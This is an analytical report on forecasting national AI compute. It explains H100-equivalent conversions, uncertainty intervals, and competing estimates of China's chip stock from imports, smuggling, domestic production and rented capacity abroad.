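# Forecasting national AI compute: how uncertain are chips, memory and energy efficiency?

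## What does a forecast of national AI compute add up?

A forecast of national AI compute estimates how much computing power for artificial intelligence a country will have at a future date. AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips, called accelerators, to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute whose datasets underlie much of the work in this field.

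To forecast a country's AI compute, forecasters estimate how many accelerators it has, how many more it will get and how fast each one is, then multiply the number of each type by its speed and add the results. This method works for any country, but most published forecasts compare the United States with China. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, and much of the argument over those restrictions depends on how much compute China has despite them.

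### The parts of an accelerator

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer installs. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor dies, so a forecaster who mistook dies for packages would double the estimate of Huawei's output. This report counts each finished package as one accelerator.

Epoch AI describes what is inside the package in a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. The processor die, or logic die, does the arithmetic. Factories print many dies on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 mm across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, and some come out defective. The share that works is called the yield. Larger dies are more likely to be defective, and no single die can be much bigger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory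 dies, sits next to them. Processor and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Advanced packaging is the factory step that joins these parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading accelerators, calls its version CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM.

An accelerator needs all of these parts. A country with enough processor dies for a million accelerators but only enough HBM for 300,000 can finish only 300,000, so anyone forecasting production has to find the scarcest part first.

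Throughput is the number of arithmetic operations an accelerator can perform per second, written FLOP/s. It depends on how many bits represent each number, typically 16, 8 or 4 (FP16, FP8, FP4). Halving the bits roughly doubles the throughput, so a throughput figure is of little use without the number format. Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on one accelerator before engineers have to spread it over several. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor. If it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle.

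AI tasks differ in how much arithmetic and memory bandwidth they need. A language model answering a question first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved. It then generates the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode, which requires the accelerator to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Huawei sells its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same processor die. The 950PR, intended for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 4 terabytes per second. A forecast that counts only arithmetic throughput gives the two versions equal weight.

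### Adding up unlike chips

Since one accelerator may be many times faster than another, a count of units says little about a country's total. Forecasters usually convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI defines the conversion like this:

> H100e per unit = the chip's rated dense 8-bit throughput ÷ the H100's rated dense 8-bit throughput

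Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because the major AI laboratories now use them widely to train and run models. "Dense" excludes sparsity, a mode in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation.

Google's TPU7x chip, for example, has a peak 8-bit throughput of 4,614 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second), according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s but notes in a footnote that this is with sparsity and that the figure without it is half as large, 1,979. Dividing 4,614 by 1,979 gives 2.33, so a million TPU7x chips amount to about 2.3 million H100e. Using the figure with sparsity would give 1.17 and undercount the TPU7x chips' compute by half.

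Converting chip counts to H100e can change a comparison a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. In H100e, Nvidia's lead grows to roughly 25-fold, with 23 million against Huawei's 880,000, because the average Nvidia unit is worth about 3.9 H100e and the average Huawei unit about 0.6.

Official Chinese statistics use a different unit, exaFLOP/s (a million teraFLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official total of 788 exaFLOP/s for June 2025. An H100 is rated at about 990 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits without sparsity, so the official total equals the rated throughput of about 800,000 H100s. All of these figures are theoretical ratings that leave out memory, networking and software.

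### Stock and flow

The compute a country has on a given date is a stock, and what it adds over a period is a flow. The two are easy to confuse, as two Epoch AI analyses with apparently contradictory titles show. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, measures a flow, the compute that chip companies sell each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, measures the stock, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both can be right, because they measure different quantities and the second covers a longer period that includes a surge of sales in 2023. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock would eventually slow to the same rate.

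For a single country the basic identity is:

> next year's stock = this year's stock + imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − retirements

Each term is the number of units of each chip model times that model's H100e per unit, summed over all models. "Imports" means legal imports minus any chips that leave the country again.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, applies the same arithmetic to the past, adding up the chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in and made at home. The legal purchases include about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to satisfy US export rules. At 0.15 H100e each, they add up to only 224,000 H100e. Smuggled chips tend to be the fastest available, because slower ones aren't worth the risk, so each adds far more to the total. A forecaster who applied one average speed to chips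 from every source would get the total wrong even if the unit counts were exact.

Forecasters omit retirements more often than any other term. Epoch AI does not subtract them from its sales totals, and the ChinaTalk estimate ignores chips that have burnt out. This matters little while a stock is growing quickly. At 3.3-fold growth a year, accelerators more than three years old make up about 3% of the total (1 ÷ 3.3³), so scrapping all of them would barely change it. At 1.5-fold growth, they would make up 30%. Omitting retirements is therefore riskiest for countries that have trouble getting new chips.

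Epoch AI's count may also include chips that are not yet running, because it tries to count chips that suppliers have delivered, and operators may need weeks or months to install them. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, a three-month delay would make the delivered total about a third larger than the total in operation.

### Location, ownership and access

The identity does not define which chips count as a country's. ChinaTalk treats a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the American cloud company Oracle, as the largest unknown in estimating how much compute the Chinese company ByteDance and its peers can use abroad. That compute could be counted as Malaysia's by location, America's by ownership, or China's if a Chinese company uses it.

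Epoch AI tracks the location and ownership of chips in separate datasets. Its import data, summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*, use customs records and estimates of domestic production to track where chips end up. *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are located. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, whereas the import data put about 10% of the compute since 2022 in China. The two figures cover different periods, and the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's separate estimate of smuggling covers only hardware that physically entered China.

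Access is the broadest of these measures and the hardest to determine. More than a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate for China is chips in other countries that Chinese companies can access through the cloud. American customers could presumably rent some of the same chips. Adding up every country's accessible compute would therefore count some chips twice, which cannot happen when chips are counted by location.

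The gap between owning and using compute also exists within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they rely on and rent the rest from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). None of the measures shows what a government can command, either. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found Swiss-headquartered companies in nine positions of the AI supply chain, but only one such activity located in Switzerland. Vietnamese-headquartered companies were in one position, while four activities were located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that the location of a company's headquarters or factory doesn't establish government control.

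The compute located in a country is the natural measure for questions about electricity supply. The compute its companies can access is a better guide to which models they could train this year, although a foreign government or data center owner can cut off that access.

### Ranges, and how forecasters calculate them

Hardly any of these quantities are public, so careful forecasters give ranges. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Even if a forecaster judges uncertainty well, about one in ten of these intervals will miss the true value. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

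The interval for a total usually comes from Monte Carlo simulation. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, used this method for Huawei, whose published specifications disagree. They let the 16-bit throughput of the Ascend 910B vary between 280 and 400 teraFLOP/s and that of the 910C between 780 and 800, and also set ranges for the number of each chip that Huawei had shipped. The simulation repeatedly picks a random value from every range and converts the result to H100e. The median of these results is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the 90% interval. For Huawei's 2025 output, this gave 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

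The example of Veloria, an invented country that makes its own accelerators, shows what happens when uncertain numbers are multiplied. A forecaster estimates how many wafers its factory will process next year, how many working accelerators each wafer will yield and how fast each accelerator will be. Each estimate has a 90% interval from two-thirds to one and a half times its central value, similar to Epoch AI's typical interval.

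| Veloria (invented) | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers processed | 10,000 | 6,700–15,000 |
| Working accelerators per wafer | 20 | 13–30 |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.5 | 0.33–0.75 |
| Compute added (product of the three) | 100,000 H100e | 50,000–202,000 H100e |

The top of each input's interval is 2.25 times the bottom, and the top of the product's interval is about four times the bottom. Independent errors partly cancel, so the product's interval is narrower than the range from multiplying the three low values together (30,000 H100e) to multiplying the three high ones (nearly 340,000). The chance that all three inputs fall below their intervals at once is one in 8,000. If errors are independent and proportional (lognormal inputs), the product's interval runs from the central estimate divided by about 2.02 to the central estimate multiplied by the same factor, which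 is 1.5 to the power √3.

Treating the three inputs as independent is a strong assumption. If one hidden cause, such as a shortage of good equipment, pushed all three up or down together, the full range from 30,000 to 340,000 would apply again. Errors can also offset each other. For example, a factory that agrees to sell slower chips gets more working accelerators from each wafer, but their average speed is lower.

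Adding a well-known quantity narrows the relative range again. Suppose everyone agrees that Veloria already has 300,000 H100e, and it neither imports nor retires any. Its stock next year will be between 350,000 and 502,000, so the top of the range is only 1.4 times the bottom. A forecast of a country's stock can look precise even when the forecast of its new production is poor.

Shared sources of uncertainty also affect comparisons between countries or companies. Epoch AI warns that the intervals for two Nvidia customers can overlap even when it is implausible that the one with the lower estimate has more compute. Much of each interval may reflect uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, and a higher total would raise both estimates.

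A simulation cannot correct errors in its inputs. ChinaTalk simulated chip smuggling into China in 2025 with 200,000 random draws and got a central estimate of 240,000 H100e. After news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling, and the central estimate rose to 312,000. More draws would have smoothed the original distribution without moving it towards the new figure.

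### Who makes the forecasts, and who uses them

Research institutes such as Epoch AI publish most of the open data. Commercial analysts sell more detailed work to investors and the industry. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts Huawei's output from factory capacity and yield. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC projects that China will reach 2,782 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision by 2028. Governments also make estimates. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of the estimate by You and colleagues, who suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely within China.

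These groups rely heavily on one another's estimates. You et al. took their estimate for the Ascend 910C largely from SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also used Epoch AI's data to chart computing clusters planned through 2030, but they left out China because so little is known about its plans. Two forecasts may therefore agree because they started from the same number, so their sources are worth checking.

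The estimates matter most for export policy. Under recent US rules, companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sales will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* offers its data for testing that condition, by converting chip sales into the wafers, memory and packaging they consume. Estimates of smuggling also inform the debate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, and discussed that finding alongside new legislation in Congress.

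Several of the people who estimate national compute also take sides in the debate over China's access to it. ChinaTalk's author wants cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers to the US government. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes compute as the main measure of competition between the US and China and treats the need to curb China's access to advanced chips as common ground. Stratechery's *AI Chips*, by contrast, supports the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

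A forecast that takes a side can still be right, but its position is a reason to check which way its assumptions lean. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. It assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates it cites, and still finds that Huawei would reach only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. The assumption is cautious because it favors Huawei, against the paper's own conclusion. But it was less generous than it looked, because You and colleagues give 800,000 as their best estimate for that year.

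## How well do we know what each country has today?

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the compute a country already has. Even the world total has to be estimated. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but not its sales of each chip, so Epoch AI estimates unit sales from revenue and prices. It can check the result against one disclosure from Nvidia, which said it had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

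The range for Google is wider. Epoch AI puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. An error of 1.4 million H100e, the width of that interval, would change the American total by roughly a tenth, but it would be about as large as all the chips that China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025. Chinese buyers and their suppliers also often have reasons to hide what they have.

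### Counting China's chips by channel

In 2026 ChinaTalk added up China's compute from four channels.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

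Legal imports are the best known, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much about their Chinese sales. Besides the H20s, China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 (62,000 H100e), 121,000 of the A800 (38,000 H100e) and 116,000 of the H800, which counts the same as an H100. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. Nvidia designed them for China after the export controls of October 2022 and could sell them there for about a year. Most of the uncertainty about legal imports concerns the A100, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide and forecasters have to guess how many went to China.

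Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China. The largest of the other designers, Alibaba's T-Head, has sold some 470,000 chips, but they are slow, so they add only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk's figures for several smaller companies stop in the middle of 2025, so the total combines figures from different dates. It is also already out of date. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, whereas *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites 907,000 sold by the end of March 2026. The difference equals nearly 200,000 H100e.

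Remote access is the largest channel and, in absolute terms, the most uncertain. US export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries, with some limits on who the customers are and how they use the chips. No public register of these rentals exists. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

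ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate the total compute that Chinese companies use abroad. It set a range for each known cluster, of which Oracle's in Johor is the largest. It then used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. A few sites have confirmed chip counts, so their ranges are narrow. ChinaTalk multiplied the sum by an uncertain factor to allow for undiscovered rentals. The evidence for that factor is necessarily limited, and ChinaTalk considers small cloud companies (often called neoclouds) the least understood part of the market.

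People also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk argues that delays in sending data between China and foreign data centers rule out large-scale training on them. A reader commented that such delays shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about the delays, because nearly all the traffic during training runs between chips inside the data center. An engineer in Beijing can start a job in Johor and wait for the result.

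ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is cruder than its intervals for the four channels. Its ends are, to within rounding, the sums of the channels' lower and upper bounds, which would give a 90% interval only if all four estimates were too high or too low at once. If their errors were independent, the same channel ranges would give roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some dependence is likely, but it would narrow the range further by making the errors partly cancel, since a Chinese company that can rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them. The published interval is probably too wide for the ranges that went into it. But those ranges may themselves be too narrow, and ChinaTalk claims confidence in its total only to within an order of magnitude.

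### Estimating what smugglers hide

ChinaTalk took its 2024 smuggling figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated 140,000 chips with an interval from about 17,500 to 780,000, a 45-fold range. ChinaTalk counted every chip as one H100e because it assumed that smugglers dealt mainly in H100s and H200s. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, which would lower the total to about 103,000 H100e.

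Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a more elaborate method to estimate that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain outside China and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total separately at each end and combines the two results.

Epoch AI's estimate of the export end, which it calls diversion, begins with a list of alleged cases from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found the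 equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so about 50,000 are missing.

Epoch AI scales down the alleged amounts because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that is detected.

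Dividing by the share of smuggling that reporters and prosecutors discover affects the estimate more than any earlier step. Suppose the discounts leave 150,000 H100e that arrived. If 80% of smuggling is discovered, the true total is about 190,000 H100e. At 25%, Epoch AI's central value, it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. These totals span nearly the same range as Epoch AI's own interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so better information about the known cases would hardly narrow that interval.

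No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where about a quarter of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about a third are. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because a chip smuggler who gets caught leaves records of earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 15% from one of 50%. Epoch AI gives the range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote.

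The resale estimate, made at the Chinese end, multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit to 40,000 for the months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20, because the Financial Times found one dealer who sold almost $400 million worth of chips during that period. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and scales up the total to include the rest. The result is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

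Epoch AI then averages random draws from both estimates, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the range and raises the lower bound to 290,000, although neither estimate's own lower bound is above 230,000. This is valid if the two estimates' errors are independent, but they may not be entirely. Several cases appear on both lists, and the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in China may include some from the Supermicro case. The published interval is therefore probably a little too narrow.

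Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise China's total by about 210,000 H100e, or 7%. Most of the gap comes from the mix of chips assumed. Epoch AI counts less than a quarter more chips than ChinaTalk (466,000 against 378,000), but it assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e. The unit therefore matters when comparing smuggling figures. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "over 450,000" smuggled chips, which would come to about 640,000 H100e at Epoch AI's average mix.

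Trade statistics can provide evidence of chip smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. According to a summary by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is in line with AI servers and far more than ordinary servers cost.

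The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where they are sent next. A server shipped legally from Malaysia through Hong Kong could produce the same mismatch. If the whole gap were smuggled chips, it would amount to perhaps 140,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's known cases. Adding that figure to the other estimates could count some chips twice, because the known cases may already include them.

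C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government and trade records for restricted chips. It covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents name, so it says its count is almost certainly too low. All of this evidence makes smuggling on a scale of hundreds of thousands of H100e hard to doubt, but it doesn't settle whether the number is 300,000 or 1.5 million.

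### Working back from the workloads

The day after ChinaTalk published its count of chips, it published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, based on demand. He estimated how much work China's AI systems do and how many chips that work requires.

Answering users' requests, known as inference, takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest share, 50,000, serves businesses that send requests to a model from their own software. Corvino based this estimate on OpenAI's disclosures about its heaviest business customers, guesses for other American suppliers, and an assumption that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total. Another 45,000 covers surveillance, military and industrial uses, and Corvino is least confident in this figure. Casual users, of whom there are 300 million, need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

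Chips that serve users sit idle at night and between requests. Corvino assumed that they are busy 55% of the time, so the 237,000 H100e needed at full use imply an installed base of 431,000. For training, Corvino took the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, added half in case the company underreported, and extrapolated to 20 Chinese developers. Adding other kinds of model brought the total to 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. Serving and training together need roughly 558,000 H100e, which Corvino regards as the smallest fleet that could do the work.

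Corvino estimated China's total compute by dividing this minimum by the share of the whole fleet in use, which allows for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet running. The total is 5.6 million H100e if the share is 10%, 2.8 million at 20% and 1.9 million at 30%, and Corvino considers all three plausible. Raising the share from 10% to 11% lowers the estimate by about 500,000 H100e, while raising it from 29% to 30% lowers it by only about 64,000. ChinaTalk's figure of 186,000 H100e per percentage point is an average over the range.

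The last division also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. On average, only about 271,000 are in use: 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published 2.8 million. A fleet of 2.8 million would mean that only about one chip in ten was in use.

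The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates proves little. The two authors didn't compare numbers until both had finished, which rules out copying, and ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that it may be on the right track. Corvino concedes that the estimates could both be wrong in ways that cancel out. But any supply count between 1.9 and 5.6 million, nearly the whole range of the supply estimate, would have fitted some plausible utilisation rate, so the test was very unlikely to fail. The closeness of the match adds little, because two sound estimates with errors as large as their ranges suggest would land within 3% of each other only about one time in twenty.

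The supply count and the demand estimate also measure slightly different things. The supply count includes a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Corvino's 20% refers to chips that China has bought. Without the rented chips, the supply count falls to 1.8 million H100e, and the demand estimate matches it only if about 31% of the fleet is in use.

The demand method is much better at setting a minimum than at forecasting. If Corvino's workload estimates are roughly right, China is very unlikely to have less than half a million H100e in service. Corvino also modelled 2-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold growth in inference during 2026, which gave fleets of about 5, 11 and 22 million H100e with utilisation kept at 20%. But with five times the inference, the minimum fleet would be about 2.3 million H100e, less than the 2.8 million that China supposedly already had. On these numbers, China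 could have met much of the new demand by using idle chips.

### Beijing's total, and a look from above

The Chinese government publishes a total of its own, though outsiders can't easily check it. The reader who questioned ChinaTalk's view of rented chips also linked to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which reportedly put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is 1,590 exaFLOP/s. The figure came without a number format, and the conversion depends on it:

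| If the official figure is for | H100's rated throughput (dense) | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 990 teraFLOP/s | 1.6 million H100e |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 800,000 H100e |

The 16-bit reading is more likely, because earlier official totals used that format. Its total of 1.6 million H100e would also fit ChinaTalk's count quite well, since it falls between 1.4 million for legal imports and domestic chips and 1.8 million with smuggled chips included. Official statistics presumably leave out chips in other countries.

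The growth is harder to believe. The official total for June 2025 was 788 exaFLOP/s, so it would have doubled in six months. At 16 bits, the increase equals about 810,000 H100s. Huawei produced about 530,000 H100 equivalents in all of 2025, according to You and colleagues, and Nvidia's legal sales of the H20 had stopped in April. Smuggling and the smaller Chinese designers could supply part of the difference but probably not all of it. Officials may have started to count systems they had left out before, or the two totals may use different number formats. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't calculate a growth rate from the two figures.

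Researchers can use satellite images to test such totals one site at a time. Cottier and Bye examined Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. From the size and number of cooling units on four buildings, they estimated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Moving fans and a plume of vapor suggested that three of the buildings were in use, while the fourth had shown no sign of operating. They then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened, and estimated that 81,000 H100e were in operation, with an interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

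Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and after a broad search Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. China would need more than 20 sites of that size to hold the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates it has. Unless that estimate is too high, most of the country's chips must be in smaller data centers or in ones that nobody has identified. Even at a site that analysts can photograph, the top of the interval is four times the bottom.

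### Why China's share is 5%, 10%, an eighth or 15%

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute differ by a factor of three, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | China's share | What counts as China's |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners (end of 2025) | just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought, without smuggled or rented ones |
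| Epoch AI, chip imports (since 2022) | about 10% | Chips that ended up in China, including those made there |
| ChinaTalk (2026) | about an eighth | Chips in China plus those that Chinese companies can rent abroad |
| Pilz and colleagues (March 2025) | 15% | Publicly known AI supercomputers located in China |

Most of these shares can be reproduced by adding up the channels ChinaTalk lists. ChinaTalk compares its total with the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the leading designers have sold worldwide. Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of that. Adding the other Chinese designers' chips raises the share to 7%, smuggled chips raise it to 9%, and rented chips raise it to 14%. That final share is about a seventh, though ChinaTalk reports an eighth. The match at the low end is expected because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI.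 Still, people who give shares as different as 5% and 14% may agree on the chip counts and differ only in which channels they include.

A chip's owner may not be its user, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes, so the 5% is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can do. The 10% comes from Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced on 27 October 2026.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, reached their 15% by a different method. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and news reports for individual AI systems with at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest at the time, and found about 500 that had opened since 2019. They estimate that these cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they consider the distribution between countries broadly representative.

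Estimating national shares from the dataset assumes that it covers every country equally well, which is a strong assumption when about five-sixths of the world's capacity is missing. Suppose the dataset covers 15% of the world's capacity but 30% of China's, because Chinese local governments like to announce new computing centers. China's true share would then be 7.5%, not the recorded 15%. If Chinese operators were unusually secretive, its true share would be higher than 15%. Federal Reserve staff, using Epoch AI's data on clusters, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. China surely has more capacity than the recorded total, but so does every other country, so its true share could be higher or lower than the recorded one. Part of the gap between 15% and 10% may also reflect a real decline, because Epoch AI's ownership data show China's share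 falling over time.

The measures agree better for the United States. Pilz and colleagues put its share of recorded performance at 75%. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 is there. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, but that figure includes their chips in other countries.

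### The rest of the world

If 72% of compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, all other countries share the remaining 18%. That would be about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, somewhat less than Google's TPUs alone. Pilz and colleagues likewise found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now have only marginal shares.

Almost every country keeps customs records, so the explorer's method is one of the few that can cover dozens of countries at once. But customs codes weren't designed for counting AI chips. Nvidia declares its accelerators under the same code as graphics cards, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Prices help identify AI servers, as they did with the Malaysian ones, because few other computers cost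 $100,000.

Re-exports are a bigger problem, because a chip can cross several borders before anyone uses it. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data platform OEC, shows Hong Kong as the world's largest importer of processor chips in 2023, ahead of mainland China, though most of those chips were only passing through. Analysts can subtract recorded re-exports, but smugglers don't declare theirs truthfully, so smuggled chips may still be counted in the last country that recorded them.

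Estimates of China's compute also depend on whether they include Hong Kong. In November 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage there, waiting to go to the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so that stockpile exceeds all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. Including Hong Kong would raise China's total by a third or more, although none of these chips is running yet.

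Data center surveys offer another way to compare countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count individual buildings and find over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China. They put the United States at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, the rest of Asia and the Pacific at about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14, and Latin America at about 2. These figures would give China 22% of the total, well above any of the estimates of its share of AI compute, because much of China's capacity serves ordinary computing and Chinese accelerators perform less computation per watt. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed from one another by a factor of 15.

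For smaller countries such as Malaysia, miscounting a single company's chips can distort the national total. Megaspeed imported 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find only 86,000, so an analyst who counted every import would have overstated the company's fleet by more than half.

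## How predictable are the speed and number of accelerators?

The speed of accelerators and the number a country gets need separate forecasts. The speeds of chips on sale are public, and speed has risen fairly steadily for more than a decade. But sales figures are mostly secret, and output can stall when a single factory step falls behind. Speed and numbers are linked, though, because designers make accelerators faster partly by putting more silicon into each one, so the same factory can make fewer of them.

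### How quickly chips get faster

Growth in accelerator speed has a narrower range than most other inputs to a compute forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators commonly used in machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Their throughput in a 32-bit number format (FP32) doubled every 2.3 years, with an interval from 2.1 to 2.6. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found the same rate at 16 bits, about 36% a year. Over four years, that rate multiplies throughput by 3.3, or by 2.9 to 3.7 across the interval.

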